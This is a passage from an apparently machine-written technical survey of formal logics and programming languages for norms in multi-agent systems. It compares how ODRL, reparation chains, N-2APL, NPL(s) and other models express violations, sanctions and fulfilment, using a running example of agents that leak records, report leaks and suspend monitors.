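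Labels of this kind don't distinguish repeated breaches of one norm. If A leaks one record at hour 0 and another at hour 10, V1 becomes true at hour 0 and the second leak leaves it true. If M reports neither, V2 becomes true at hour 24, and nothing changes at hour 34 when the second report is overdue. A rule about A's third violation in 30 days could never apply, because the count would never pass one. Naming the record in the label, as the library names the book, would distinguish these two leaks, but not two leaks of the same record. The company could reset V1 to false after dealing with each leak, but it would then lose its history of earlier leaks.

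The logic of deadlines in *Meeting the Deadline*, by Dignum, Broersen and colleagues, had a similar problem. Under its definition of an obligation, there could never be a violation if somebody performed the required action, so it couldn't handle a repeated duty such as paying rent, where a tenant who pays in May can still default in June.

### A violation with a name and a date

Mellema and Dignum (2022), in *Linking sanctions to norms in practice*, add the missing details. They wanted a notation for social simulations, which are programs that model how groups of people behave, and in which agents often react to each other's breaches. Written on one line, their violation operator is

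Viol(i, a, t₀, t₁, p)

It means that agent a violated norm i at time t₁ by bringing about p, which has counted as a violation since time t₀. For an omission, p is what the agent failed to bring about, and t₀ is when the obligation took effect.

In the definition, V(i, a) marks the moments when agent a is violating norm i, and D(i, a) marks the deadlines. E(a, p) means that a's own action brings about p and that p wasn't bound to happen anyway, so A has not violated R1 if a hacker steals the records.

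A violation by an act has two conditions:

- V(i, a) holds at t₁, which is now or in the past, and E(a, p) held one step earlier.
- At every moment from t₀ to t₁, if p is true, V(i, a) is true.

The second condition requires a precise description of the forbidden act. Suppose p is just "a customer record leaves the company", and R1 has an exception for auditors. If A sends a record to the auditors at hour 5, p is true at that moment even though A hasn't violated R1. The condition then fails for the whole period, so a real leak at hour 9 won't count as a violation. Whoever writes the rule has to build the exception into p, as in "A sends a customer record to somebody other than an auditor".

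A violation by omission has four conditions:

- V(i, a) and D(i, a) both hold at t₁, which is now or in the past.
- At every moment from t₀ to t₁, if V(i, a) is true, p is false.
- The agent has not brought about p since the previous deadline or since t₀, whichever is later.
- From t₀ to t₁, there have been more deadlines than acts of bringing about p and earlier violations put together.

The last condition protects a tenant who pays two months' rent in advance. At the second deadline, the tenant has paid nothing since the first, but has made two payments for two deadlines, so there is no violation.

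If p is "M files a report", the same counting could let two reports about one leak make up for a missing report about another. Naming the record in p isn't enough, because the V and D marks belong to a norm and an agent, so a deadline for one report would also look like a deadline for the other. Giving each leak its own copy of R2, such as R2-a and R2-b, would work better. Mellema and Dignum acknowledge that their obligation operator doesn't allow two obligations with different deadlines under one norm at the same time, and separate copies also avoid this limitation. In their example, a tenant isn't obliged to pay June's rent until the tenant has paid May's or the deadline for May has passed, whereas M can owe two reports at once.

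Suppose A leaks records at hours 0 and 10, and M reports only the first. Leaving out the one-step delay between an act and its mark, the violations are:

- Viol(R1, A, start, 0, leak)
- Viol(R1, A, start, 10, leak)
- Viol(R2-b, M, 10, 34, report)

Here "start" is the time R1 took effect. S can now see that A broke R1 twice, that M missed the second report, and that the two hours R3 allows began at hour 34.

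One breach can produce several violation entries, each describing the act differently, so anyone counting violations should count breaches rather than entries. In the paper's main example, an agent who throws a can on the ground in a plaza gets one violation for throwing the can and another for littering, because throwing a can is a way of littering. A's email to a stranger could likewise produce one entry for sending the email and another for leaking a record. A rule about three violations in 30 days should therefore treat entries with the same norm, agent and time as one violation.

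The operator also has versions for repaired or punished violations, which add the time of the repair or punishment. If M's report is due at hour 24 and arrives at hour 30, the violation stays on record with hour 30 as the time of its repair. The company can then write one rule for any violation of R2 and another for violations that M hasn't repaired, so it doesn't need a single answer for every rule about whether a late report ends a violation.

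Mellema and Dignum leave open whether a computer can always reason in their logic, and how hard that reasoning is. Most companies would only need to log the norm, the agent and the two times, which is much simpler.

### Rules for violators and rules for witnesses

With the violation operator, an author can make one norm take effect when somebody breaks another. Mellema and Dignum divide such norms by who has to act. A "violation handling norm" applies to the agents who caused the violation, and a metanorm applies to the agents who see it. In the plaza, an agent who drops litter must pick it up or pay a fine. A second agent must call out the first for littering, and a third must call out the second if it doesn't. R2 and R3 apply to witnesses, whereas a rule that A must ask the recipient of a leaked record to delete it would apply to the violator.

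The paper describes metanorms as applying to agents who see a violation, but its formula for the second agent has no condition about seeing, an omission that a rule writer might copy by mistake. The duty arises from the littering itself, so an agent who was looking the other way has the duty too, just as R2 binds a monitor that had no way to know about the leak.

The duty to call out the litterer also ends when the litterer picks up the rubbish. This is sensible in a plaza, but if R2 worked the same way, M would no longer have to report a leak once A had got the recipient to delete the record. S might then never hear about an agent that often leaks records but quickly gets them deleted.

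The authors suggest that a norm of this kind could also apply to violations of itself. This would avoid an endless series of further norms, but it risks circular definitions.

### A state, an event or a finding

Even with names and dates, "A has violated R1" can describe a state A is in, an event at a particular moment, or a decision by somebody with the authority to make it. Suppose A leaks a record at hour 0, the recipient deletes it at hour 3, and S rules at hour 12 that A violated R1. The table shows how the choice of meaning affects M's duty under R2.

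| Meaning of "A has violated R1" | When it is true | When M's report is due |
|---|---|---|
| An event | At hour 0 only | Hour 24 |
| A permanent state | From hour 0 onwards | Hour 24, if the clock starts when the state begins |
| A state that ends with a repair | From hour 0 to hour 3 | Hour 24, unless the duty ends with the state |
| A finding | From hour 12 onwards | Hour 36 |

Treating a violation as a state suits rules about what an agent may do for some time afterwards, such as "A may search the whole database until A violates R1", but is awkward for duties to report. If a program checks the rules every hour and creates a duty whenever the condition is true, a permanent state will give M a new report to write every hour. Treating the violation as an event creates only one duty for each leak.

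In Mellema and Dignum's logic, violations persist, so the basic operator describes a permanent state. An author can pick out the event by requiring that the time of the violation be the present moment. Meyer illustrates another method, from work on databases, with a rule about overdrawn bank accounts. The rule creates a violation when a payment takes the balance below zero, but only if the account wasn't already in violation. This picks out the moment when the account becomes overdrawn, but the same method would hide a second leak by an A that was already in violation.

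If a repair ends the violation state, a sequence that includes a violation can count as permitted. In Meyer's original logic, whether a series of actions is permitted depends only on the state at the end. Ron van der Meyden pointed out in 1996 that, in this logic, if opening a door is permitted after killing the president, then killing the president and then opening the door is permitted as a sequence. In the company, if deletion ended the violation, "send the record out, then have it deleted" would likewise count as permitted. An author who lets repairs end a violation should therefore separately record that the violation happened.

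Marek Sergot and Robert Craven label both states and the steps between them as green (acceptable) or red (unacceptable). They require that a green step from a green state always lead to another green state, so a system can't go from a green state to a red one without a red step. But a red step can lead to a green state. If A emails a record to an outside address that turns out not to exist, A has done something forbidden, but no outsider has the record. A monitor that checked only where the records were would miss the attempt. *A Unified Logical Framework for Reasoning about Deontic Properties of Actions and States* (Kulicki, Trypuz and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of model to connect norms about actions with norms about their results.

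A finding is different because somebody has to make it. The Stanford article draws a similar distinction for permissions. An official who tells a driver "You may park here for one hour" may be giving permission, whereas a passer-by who uses the same words only describes the existing rule. When M writes "A violated R1" in its log, it describes what happened, but the same sentence in a ruling by S changes what others must do if other rules depend on S's rulings.

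The ruling can be wrong. Suppose M sends its report at hour 23, but a mail filter holds it until hour 30. If "report" means "send a report", M has fulfilled R2, but S sees an empty inbox at hour 24 and rules that M has violated R2. S could also make the opposite mistake if M forged the time on a late report. Better evidence would correct both errors, but it wouldn't settle every case. S and M might have the same facts and disagree about whether a record with the name removed is still a customer record. S might also decide that a network fault excused M, though R2 makes no exception for network faults. And until S rules, a violation may exist without a ruling.

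The choice matters most for R3. If its condition is the fact that M violated R2, S can be in breach at hour 26 even if it had no way to know that a report was due. If its condition is S's own finding that M violated R2, S can avoid the duty to suspend M by never making that finding. The company could prevent this by having somebody else make the finding, or by giving S a separate deadline for it, such as "S must decide within an hour of each deadline whether M met it".

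Separate expressions for the fact and the finding, such as violated(R2, M) and found(S, violated(R2, M)), let the company write a rule for mistakes, such as "if S found that M violated R2, and M did not violate it, S must reinstate M within an hour of learning this". With only one expression, the condition would contradict itself. A computer can't directly look up whether M violated R2, so in practice violated(R2, M) will reflect the fullest available evidence, and later evidence may change it.

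### Rules that wait forever

The definitions so far mostly cover violations, but R4 depends on a fulfilment. Fulfilment isn't simply the reverse of violation, because some rules can only be violated and others can only be fulfilled.

| Type of rule | When an agent violates it | When an agent fulfils it |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation with a deadline | When the deadline passes without the act | When the agent acts in time |
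| Obligation without a deadline | Never | When the agent acts |
| Prohibition with an end date | When the agent acts | When the end date passes without the act |
| Prohibition without an end date | When the agent acts | Never |

Both entries of "never" arise because, at any given hour, the company's log covers only the past. It can show that A has leaked a record, but not that A never will. It can also show that M has reported a leak, but if M has no deadline, it can't show that M never will. A deadline or an end date limits the question to a period that the log will eventually cover.

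A rule triggered by either of these events will never take effect, and no error message will appear. An author can find such rules by checking whether the rule named in each condition lacks the deadline or end date that the condition depends on. Duties to keep something true, such as "M must keep its logs encrypted", behave like prohibitions here because a single lapse violates them, so they need an end date too.

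The deadline must also be certain to arrive. In the plaza example, the second agent has to call out the litterer before leaving the plaza, so an agent who stays there forever never violates the norm. Mellema and Dignum's definition of an obligation requires the deadline to arrive in every possible future, so if the agent might stay forever, there is no obligation in their sense. For the company, "M must report before it next shuts down" would have the same weakness, since M could avoid a violation by staying on. A fixed number of hours is safer than an event the agent controls.

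A language that has violated(R2) can't express fulfilled(R2) as "not violated", because R2 is also unviolated before any leak and during the 24 hours that M has to report one. If R4's condition were "if M has not violated R2", S would have to answer a report that doesn't exist. Kanger's constant d doesn't make this distinction, since it treats "all demands are met" as the opposite of "some demand has been violated". Using "not fulfilled" to mean "violated" is more harmful, because if R3's condition were "if M has not fulfilled R2", S would have to suspend M before anything had gone wrong. An instance of R2 can be pending, fulfilled, violated or expired, or there may be no instance yet, so a program has to store more than a yes-or-no value.

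The two rules also differ in when they can be fulfilled. M fulfils R2 as soon as it reports, but if R1 runs for a quarter, A can fulfil it only when the quarter ends, however careful A has been until then. The length of the period therefore matters. If R1 ended only when the company retired A, A would fulfil it too late for any reward to be useful, but if R1 lasted one day, A would earn a reward for very little.

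An agent can also fulfil a prohibition by doing nothing. If the company switches A off in January and back on in March, A will have leaked nothing for most of the quarter because it wasn't running. A company that wants to reward careful work should add a second condition, for instance that A handled at least a thousand customer requests that quarter.

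## Languages with a fixed place for the consequence of a violation

In many rule languages, each norm has a place where the author writes what follows if an agent breaks it, much like the "or else" in the grammar of institutions. These languages have no expression like violated(R1). The software detects a violation and applies the consequence the author wrote. This ties the consequence to the norm, so if the company amends R1, the response changes with it.

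The place for the consequence can hold a further duty in some languages but only a fact in others. This difference mostly determines how much of R1 to R4 an author can write this way.

### One further duty: ODRL

The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) is a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for stating what people and programs may do with documents, music, data and other assets. *ODRL Information Model 2.2* has permissions, prohibitions and duties. A prohibition can have a "remedy", which is a duty that takes effect when somebody does the forbidden act. A duty can have a "consequence", which is a second duty that takes effect when somebody fails to perform the first. In the standard's examples, an organisation that indexes a dataset despite a ban must anonymise it, and a person who fails to delete a document must pay 10 euros to a charity and still delete the document.

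R1 and R2 could look like this, with invented names for the parties and the records:

```
"prohibition": [{
  "assignee": "ex:A",
  "action": "distribute",
  "target": "ex:customerRecords",
  "remedy": [{
    "assignee": "ex:M",
    "action": "inform",
    "informedParty": "ex:S"
  }]
}]
```

The assignee is the party that a rule binds. A duty may name its own assignee, so this remedy binds M even though A broke the prohibition. The 24-hour limit would go in a constraint on the remedy.

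R3 doesn't fit because it would have to be a consequence of M's failure to report, and ODRL doesn't allow a remedy to have a consequence. Nor can a consequence have its own consequence, so the nesting always stops after one step. The author could instead write R2 as a separate obligation, with S's duty to suspend M as its consequence. R2 would then need a constraint meaning "A has leaked a record", and the author would have to define a term for that. ODRL can therefore join R1 to R2 or R2 to R3, but not all three.

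Even the part that fits has the wrong meaning. Under the standard, performing the remedy sets the prohibition back to "not infringed", so M's report would clear A's leak. Similarly, a missed duty with a consequence counts as fulfilled only after both the duty and the consequence have been performed, so M would fulfil R2 only when M had reported and S had suspended M. These definitions suit a violator who makes amends, such as the person who deletes the document late and pays the charity, but a monitor's report doesn't make up for a leak.

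W3C also recommends that software provide a way to satisfy the original duty after its deadline has passed. M's report at hour 30 could then count towards fulfilling R2.

ODRL provides for fulfilment only as a condition for a permission. In an example from a W3C draft on how software should evaluate ODRL policies, Billie may play a song once Sony has received 5 euros. It doesn't matter who pays, because an employer might pay for its staff. The company could use the same form to let A run bulk searches after completing a privacy check, but not to express R4, which puts a duty on S when M fulfils R2.

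According to the draft, neither the text of the standard nor its vocabulary accurately describes how evaluation software should behave. Until that changes, a company should test how its software treats remedies before relying on them.

### Chains of duties

Governatori and Rotolo (2006), in *Logic of Violations*, use an operator, ⊗, that lets a single rule hold a sequence of obligations of any length. Each obligation after the first compensates for the violation of the one before it. The formula a ⊗ b ⊗ c means that a is obligatory, that b becomes obligatory if a doesn't happen, and that c becomes obligatory if b doesn't happen either.

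R1 to R3 become one line:

(A keeps customer records inside the company) ⊗ (M reports to S) ⊗ (S suspends M)

The operator gives only the order of the duties, so the author has to write each deadline into the duty itself, as in "M reports to S within 24 hours of the leak".

The chain has the right agents in the right order, but it misrepresents compensation. If M reports on time, A's leak counts as compensated for. If M doesn't report and S suspends M, the missing report counts as compensated for, although S may still not know about the leak. The operator works better when the violator has to remedy the violation, as in "A keeps customer records inside the company ⊗ A has the leaked record deleted within 4 hours ⊗ A pays for the customer's identity protection".

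Like a nested "or else", a chain has no place for R4. It also can't branch. If a leak should oblige M to report it and A to seek deletion, the author must write two chains that start with R1 and amend both whenever R1 changes.

Lang (2020), in *A Reduction in Violation Logic*, proves that a substantial part of this logic translates into classical modal logic, which has a symbol for obligation but no ⊗. A reasoning program therefore doesn't need a special method for handling chains in that part. The translation doesn't help with R2 and R3, because the problem there is the meaning of the chain.

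### Two layers of rules

Dastani, Grossi and colleagues, in *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics*, present a programming language that separates "brute" facts, such as a passenger being on the platform, from "institutional" facts, such as a violation having occurred. Two layers of rules connect them:

- A counts-as rule derives institutional facts. Its condition can contain facts of both kinds.
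- A sanction rule derives brute facts from institutional ones.

In the railway example, being on the platform without a ticket counts as a violation, which results in a 10-euro fine. Another rule uses a special violation symbol that the system never allows to become true, so a passenger without a ticket can't board the train.

After each action by an agent, the system updates the brute facts, applies the counts-as rules until they add nothing new, and then applies the sanction rules. It imposes the fine itself, without giving any agent a duty to do so. Dastani and colleagues leave policing agents and norms with deadlines to future work.

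Violations can still build on each other, because a counts-as rule can have a violation in its condition. Aştefănoaei, Dastani and colleagues (2009), in *On the Semantics and Verification of Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of a driver who commits one violation by speeding and another by not paying the fine on time. Their version of the language has variables, so an author can write R1 to R4 for any record R:

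```
Counts-as rules:
  leaked(R) => viol1(R)
  viol1(R), due2(R), not reported(R) => viol2(R)
  missed(R), due3(R), not suspended(m) => viol3(R)
  viol1(R), reported(R), not missed(R) => ful2(R)
  ful2(R), due4(R), not answered(R) => viol4(R)

Sanction rules:
  viol2(R) => missed(R)
```

The facts due2, due3 and due4 mean that the deadlines of R2, R3 and R4 have passed. Only agents' actions trigger the rules in this language, so whoever writes the rules has to add a clock as another agent, whose action at hour 24 makes due2(R) true.

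The sanction rule at the end records a violation rather than punishing it. The system recomputes the institutional facts after every action, so when M reports at hour 30, the condition for viol2(R) fails and the violation disappears. The sanction rule keeps a record of it by storing a brute fact, missed(R), at hour 24. R3 depends on that fact, which shows that a further norm can depend on the result of a sanction. If the company also wanted a lasting record of S's violations, it would need similar sanction rules for viol3 and viol4.

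The fact ful2(R) is an addition too. Aştefănoaei and colleagues put rewards outside the scope of their paper, but the grammar accepts any institutional fact, so an author can define a fulfilment.

These rules record a violation if S does nothing, but they don't notify S of its duty. The language doesn't assume that agents can reason about norms, so the company would have to notify S by some other means.

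#### When the system checks

A sanction can itself cause a violation. Aştefănoaei and colleagues describe a driver who is fined for running a red light. The fine is taken automatically from the driver's bank account and pushes it past the bank's debt limit, which carries its own penalty. In the original language, the system doesn't look for new violations after applying sanctions, and they conclude that the bank's penalty can never apply. Their definitions suggest a milder problem. The overdraft remains among the brute facts, so the system would find it after the next action by any agent, unless that action had topped up the account. For R3 the delay is harmless, because S has two hours to act and the clock's next action triggers another check.

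They fix the problem by having the system alternate between the two layers until neither adds anything new. This finds the overdraft immediately, but the process might never end. For example, a rule that fined people for unpaid fines could produce fines on fines without limit. To prevent this, they restrict the form of the facts that a sanction rule may produce, so that no round can create a longer expression than the last.

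The system can also check separately from the agents' actions, as when a shop's staff look at camera footage later. In the loosest arrangement that Aştefănoaei and colleagues describe, somebody could take a product from a shop and return it before any check. The company would have the same problem if it checked only every four hours. If it checked at hours 24 and 28, S could suspend M at hour 27, an hour late, and the system would find M suspended and record no violation of R3.

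### A sanction inside the norm: N-2APL

In N-2APL, a language for programming agents that weigh up whether to obey, the sanction is part of the norm. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2012), in *Programming Norm-Aware Agents*, write an obligation as

⟨c, O(i, o), d, s⟩

If condition c holds, agent i must bring about o before deadline d, or the organisation running the system will add s to the environment. For example, a conference reviewer must return a review before the organisers notify authors of their decisions, or go on a blacklist. A prohibition has F in place of O, and the agent incurs the sanction every time it does the forbidden thing.

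The sanction s is a single fact, so the author can't put another agent's duty there, and there is no slot for fulfilment. But c describes the environment and s changes it, so the sanction of one norm can be the condition of the next:

- R1: ⟨true, F(A, sent_out), none, leaked⟩
- R2: ⟨leaked, O(M, reported), 24 hours, missed⟩
- R3: ⟨missed, O(S, suspended), 2 hours, failed⟩

For R4, the author has to describe a timely report in the condition, for instance as a report with no "missed" on record.

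In N-2APL, the sanction also affects what an agent chooses to do. Each agent ranks its goals and the sanctions it wants to avoid, and follows this ranking when it can't do everything. Whether M reports therefore depends on how "missed" ranks. An author may have chosen "missed" simply as a signal for R3, but if M's programmer ranks it below routine work, a busy M will skip the report. The ranking has to account for the suspension that follows "missed".

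A missed deadline causes more trouble. N-2APL agents drop any plan they can't finish in time, because they will incur the sanction anyway. If M couldn't report by hour 24, it wouldn't report at hour 30 either. S would know that M had failed, but might never hear about the leak. The company could add a norm requiring M to report by hour 48 if it misses the first deadline, with a sanction that matters to M.

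Alechina and colleagues give a scheduling method whose running time grows with the square of the number of plans, but it works only for prohibitions without deadlines. They prove that real-time deadlines on prohibitions make the agent's decisions intractable, meaning that the time needed can become impractically long. A company that wanted fast decisions would have to leave R1 without an end date, and so couldn't reward A for fulfilling it.

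### Alice, Bob and the fine: NPL and NPL(s)

The Normative Programming Language (NPL) originally had no place for sanctions. *From Organisation Specification to Normative Programming in Multi-Agent Organisations* (Hübner, Boissier and Bordini, 2010) describes norms of the form "condition -> consequence", where the consequence is either an obligation or a failure that blocks the action. The paper treats a sanction as an obligation on somebody else to apply it. In its example, Alice has four hours to bring a value below 5, and Bob has a day to sanction Alice if the value is above 10.

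Bob's norm refers to the value, not to Alice's failure to reduce it, so a value of 12 would start both duties at once. Bob could then punish Alice while she still had almost four hours to reduce it. An author who wants Bob to wait has to refer to the violation in some way.

Yan and colleagues provided a way in NPL(s), which adds sanctions to NPL. A norm can name sanction rules to apply when its obligation ends as fulfilled, unfulfilled or inactive, so fulfilment has a slot of its own. Each sanction rule can have a condition, and it produces a fact of the form sanction(agent, content). Their program with Alice, Bob and a fine runs as follows if neither agent acts in time:

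| Second | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A value of 20 arrives, above the limit of 5 in norm n1. | Alice has 3 seconds to reach a goal, b(0). |
| 3 | Alice has not reached the goal. | The "unfulfilled" slot of n1 calls sanction rule sr1. |
| 3 | Alice is not in an emergency, so sr1 applies. | The program adds the fact sanction(alice, fine(20)). |
| 3 | This fact and another, extra(10), satisfy the condition of norm n2. | Bob has 2 seconds to apply a fine of 20 × 10 = 200. |
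| 5 | Bob has not applied the fine. | The slot of n2 calls sr2, which adds sanction(bob, remove_from_systems). |

The NPL(s) interpreter only produces facts, so an agent or the surrounding system has to act on the last one and remove Bob.

The nesting in this program depends on a sanction fact. Bob has a duty because there is a fine, not directly because Alice violated n1. If Alice had been in an emergency, she would still have violated n1, but there would have been no fine and so no duty for Bob. That is sensible for a fine, which Alice might not deserve in an emergency. It would be a mistake for a report, since S may need to hear about a leak even when A has an excuse. In such cases the author should leave the sanction rule unconditional.

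R2 to R4 use both slots:

```
norm r2: leaked(R)
   -> obligation(m, true, reported(R), '24 hours')
   if fulfilled: kept(R)
   if unfulfilled: missed(R).
norm r3: sanction(m, missed_report(R))
   -> obligation(s, true, suspended(m), '2 hours').
norm r4: sanction(m, timely_report(R))
   -> obligation(s, true, answered(R), '8 hours').
```

sanction-rule missed(R) -> sanction(m, missed_report(R)).
sanction-rule kept(R) -> sanction(m, timely_report(R)).
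```

The "true" in each obligation fills the place for the condition that must keep holding.

R1 appears only as the event leaked(R). This follows the approach of Hübner and colleagues, who implement a prohibition either by blocking the action or by obliging someone else to deal with the breach. The grammar of NPL(s) also accepts a prohibition with slots, but Yan and colleagues define "fulfilled" and "unfulfilled" only for obligations. Anyone writing R1 as a prohibition with slots would first have to check how the interpreter treats it.

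#### Testing an obligation directly

An author can also avoid the sanction fact. Hübner and colleagues note that the state of an obligation is available to the NPL interpreter as a fact and that a norm's condition can use it, although they say this feature needs further experimentation. The current documentation from moise-lang, the project that publishes NPL, lists unfulfilled(obligation(...)) among the facts that the interpreter produces, and conditions are tests on facts. R3 could therefore be:

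```
norm r3: unfulfilled(obligation(m, _, reported(R), _))
   -> obligation(s, true, suspended(m), '2 hours').
```

The underscores stand for any value. This version depends on M's violation itself, so S has a duty even if no sanction rule applied. NPL therefore has some of the freedom of languages that let any rule refer to any violation.

Hübner and colleagues translate MOISE, a language for describing organisations, into NPL. MOISE's own notation allows this freedom. In their example of a team writing a paper, one norm has the condition violation(n2) and gives the editor three hours to take on the task of sanctioning a writer who has not joined the work. Another has the condition conformance(n3) and gives the editor three hours to take on the task of rewarding a writer who has agreed to collect the references.

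Sanction rules are still useful when the response depends on the agent's history. Yan and colleagues tested NPL(s) on a control system for a laboratory plant that fills bottles with yoghurt and other liquids. The agent in charge of a filling station can tell a valve's agent to adjust its estimate of the flow, but after three violations in a row it orders the valve to clean itself. After five in a row, the agent in charge of the plant can stop sending orders to the station or ask for a manual repair. The company could handle repeated leaks this way. However, Yan and colleagues assume that the agents who carry out sanctions are obedient, whereas S might break R3.

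### Whether a fixed place is enough

The table compares how the five languages handle R3, the rule that needs two levels of violation, and what place they have for fulfilment.

| Language | What the place holds | How R3 fits | Place for fulfilment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODRL 2.2 | One further duty | Not in one structure with R1 and R2 | Only as a condition for a permission |
| Reparation chains | Any number of duties in sequence | As the third duty, but as compensation | None |
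| Two-layer programs | Brute facts | Through a stored fact | None, but the author can define a fact for it |
| N-2APL | One fact | Through that fact | None |
| NPL(s) | Names of sanction rules | Through a sanction fact or the obligation's state | Yes |

A fixed place for the consequence makes a rule easier to read. A reader who wants to know what happens after a breach of R1 can look at R1 instead of searching every other rule. Agents benefit too. In N-2APL, the organisation sends each agent the sanction together with the obligation, so the agent knows the penalty for a breach before it decides what to do.

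A fixed place for the consequence also makes rules easier to check. An ODRL policy can't contain an endless series of consequences, because the standard stops the nesting after one step. Aştefănoaei and colleagues ran their railway program through a model checker, which searches the possible runs of a program for one that breaks a stated requirement. The checker confirmed that a passenger who enters without a ticket always ends up paying. When they switched off the rule that blocks boarding, it found a run in which the passenger boards without a ticket.

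The main drawback of a fixed place is that it suits consequences that fall on the violator, such as the reviewer's blacklisting or the passenger's fine, but not R2 and R3, which bind other agents. ODRL and reparation chains can name these other agents, but then treat those agents' actions as making up for the breach. The other three languages avoid this by recording a fact that can trigger a separate norm.

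That workaround loses much of the benefit of the fixed place. The chain is no longer in one place, so a reader has to search for norms that mention "missed". Norms can also form a loop, since a fact can trigger a norm that produces more facts. The author has to spell the fact the same way in both places. If r3 had the condition sanction(m, missed_reports(R)), with an extra "s", the program would still be valid, but S would never have to suspend anybody.

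Rules about violations in general are also awkward to express in these languages. Suppose A is subject to twenty rules and M must report a breach of any of them. With fixed places, the author has to write M's duty, or something that leads to it, into all twenty. NPL(s) reduces the work because many norms can call the same sanction rule, but each norm still has to name it. If somebody later adds a twenty-first rule and forgets to do so, M won't have to report breaches of that rule.

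## Agent norm languages in which any rule can depend on another's violation

A company that wants M to report any breach of A's twenty rules would ideally add one rule, with the condition "if A violates any rule". This requires a language in which authors can use a violation as a condition in any rule, just as they can use "it is after 6 p.m." Mellema and Dignum's notation allows this, since one norm can take effect when somebody breaks another. Several older languages allow it too, but they differ in how an author identifies the broken rule, and most can't fully express "any rule".

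### Primary and secondary norms

López y López, Luck and d'Inverno, in *A Normative Framework for Agent-Based Systems*, a conference paper from 2005, describe pairs of "interlocking" norms. Keeping or breaking the primary norm brings the secondary norm into force. For example, once employees have done their work, the employer has to pay them. Their example of a breach is a plane that can't take off, which obliges the airline to find its passengers somewhere to stay. (This may not be a true nested rule, because fog can ground a plane without anyone breaking a norm.)

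A norm in their model states its goals, the agents who must achieve them and the agents who benefit. It also has a context, which is the situation in which it applies, and it can have exceptions, rewards and punishments. The context of a secondary norm must include the success or failure of the primary norm's goals. R3 would look like this:

- Addressee: S
- Context: A has leaked a record, 24 hours have passed, and M has not reported the leak
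- Goal: S has suspended M

An author can therefore make any norm depend on any other, but only by describing the failure, not by naming the violated norm. If the company gives M 48 hours instead, somebody has to change R3 as well as R2. Without the words "24 hours have passed", which are easy to leave out, R3 would apply too early, because the model has no separate place for a deadline and treats a primary norm as violated whenever it is unfulfilled.

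An enforcement norm is a secondary norm whose goals include every punishment that the primary norm lists. If R2 lists suspension as a punishment, R3 is an enforcement norm. M can then see from R2 what will happen if it stays silent, and S can see from R3 that it must carry out the suspension. Reward norms work the same way, so R2 could list S's answer as a reward, and R4 would be the reward norm. López y López and colleagues let only designated agents punish or reward, partly because an offender might otherwise be punished several times for one offence.

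If R1 lists no punishments, R2 trivially includes all of them, so R2 counts as an enforcement norm for R1 under the definition, even though M only writes a report. A company that used the definition to find unpunished breaches would miss R1 unless it also checked for empty lists of punishments.

Enforcement norms can form an endless chain, and the paper lets whoever writes the norms decide where to stop. Its account of how an agent decides whether to obey assumes, for simplicity, that punishment always follows a violation. If M reasoned this way, it would treat suspension as certain even if S had never applied R3.

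### Norm states in electronic contracts

Oren and colleagues let an author name the norm instead of describing the failure. In their 2008 model of electronic contracts, every norm is an obligation or a permission. It has an activation condition, a condition that defines compliance, an expiration condition and a target, which is the agent it binds. A program follows each norm instance through a sequence of states, for example one state per hour, and works out which predicates are true in each. These are the most useful ones for an obligation:

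| Predicate | When it is true |
|---|---|
| instantiated | The instance comes into force in this state. |
| active | The instance is in force. |
| becomesFalse | The compliance condition has just failed, or was false when the instance began. |
| violated | The instance is in force and its compliance condition is false. |
| expires | The expiration condition is true. |
| fulfilled | The instance expires without being in violation. |
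| unfulfilled | The instance expires while in violation. |

Other norms may use all of these, because an activation condition can be any formula in the language. In the contract with the garage, a second norm requires the garage to pay a fine, and its activation condition is violated(nm1), where nm1 is the duty to repair the car. Likewise, violated(r2) can activate R3, and fulfilled(r2) can activate R4. A norm's target can also depend on another norm, so that a fine falls on whichever agent broke that other norm.

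In the garage's contract, a late repair still fulfils the duty. If the company doesn't want a late report to fulfil R2, it can use a variation that Oren and colleagues describe, in which the norm expires either when the agent acts or at the deadline. If M hasn't reported by hour 24, R2 then stays unfulfilled permanently, and a report at hour 30 doesn't trigger R4.

R2's activation condition needs more care because violated(r1) stays true after the leak and, as before, can create the same duty repeatedly. M's report would end R2, and R2 would then start again for the same leak. An author can avoid this by using becomesFalse(r1), which is true only in the state where A leaks the record. However, the model's test for "violation handlers" (norms that respond to a violation) covers only conditions that use violated(...), so it would not count R2 as one.

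This model can also express the company's general rule, because its logic has variables that can stand for norms. The condition "A is the target of norm N, and N becomes false" should cover all twenty of A's rules and any added later.

Agents that observe different events may disagree about whether someone has violated a norm. Oren and colleagues assume that a contract can specify whose records determine penalties and rewards. For R3, the company would presumably not choose M's records.

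### Expectations about expectations

Cranefield and colleagues use a broader concept than a norm. An "expectation" can come from a law, a promise or just past experience, as when people expect the sun to rise. A rule has the form c ▷ e, meaning that whenever condition c is true, e is expected. Three operators describe what has become of a rule:

- Exp(c, e): an expectation from the rule is in force.
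- Fulf(c, e): an expectation from the rule is fulfilled in this state.
- Viol(c, e): an expectation from the rule is violated in this state.

Longer versions of the operators also record the state in which the expectation began and what remains of it. All three operators can appear in the condition of another rule or in what it requires. For instance, if one rule requires a borrower to return a library book on time, a second rule can have the violation of the first as its condition and a fine as its expectation.

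The operators contain the rule itself instead of its name. With "within 24 hours" as shorthand for a longer formula, the company's rules look like this:

```
R1:  true ▷ no leak
R2:  Viol(true, no leak) ▷ report within 24 hours
R3:  Viol(Viol(true, no leak), report within 24 hours)
         ▷ suspend M within 2 hours
R4:  Fulf(Viol(true, no leak), report within 24 hours)
         ▷ answer within 8 hours
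```

R3 contains a copy of R2, which contains a copy of R1. Anyone who amends R1 therefore also has to update R2, R3 and R4, although software could insert the copies automatically.

The condition "true" in R1 creates a new expectation in every state, so each leak is a separate violation. If R1 were a single expectation that A would never leak anything, the first leak would end it and a second leak would not be a violation. But R1 as written is also fulfilled in every hour without a leak, so a reward for a whole quarter without leaks would need a separate rule.

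The logic has no variables for agents or records. If A leaked two records and M reported one, a single proposition "report" would fulfil both of M's duties, so the rule author needs a separate proposition for each record. Cranefield and colleagues leave it to future work to name the responsible agents and to let an operator refer to a set of rules. For now, a rule author can't write "if A violates any rule" without listing the rules.

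Exp lets a rule respond to a duty before anyone has kept or broken it. One use suggested in the paper is to provide resources as soon as an expectation takes effect. For example, the company could require S to give M access to the mail logs as soon as R2 applies, instead of waiting to see whether M fails. Another is a probationary period, in which an agent has limited access until it fulfils a rule, for instance by passing a test.

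#### How the monitor works

The monitoring method comes from Cranefield and Winikoff, in *Verifying social expectations by model checking truncated paths*. Their program takes a history of observed states and goes through it in order. In each state, it does three things:

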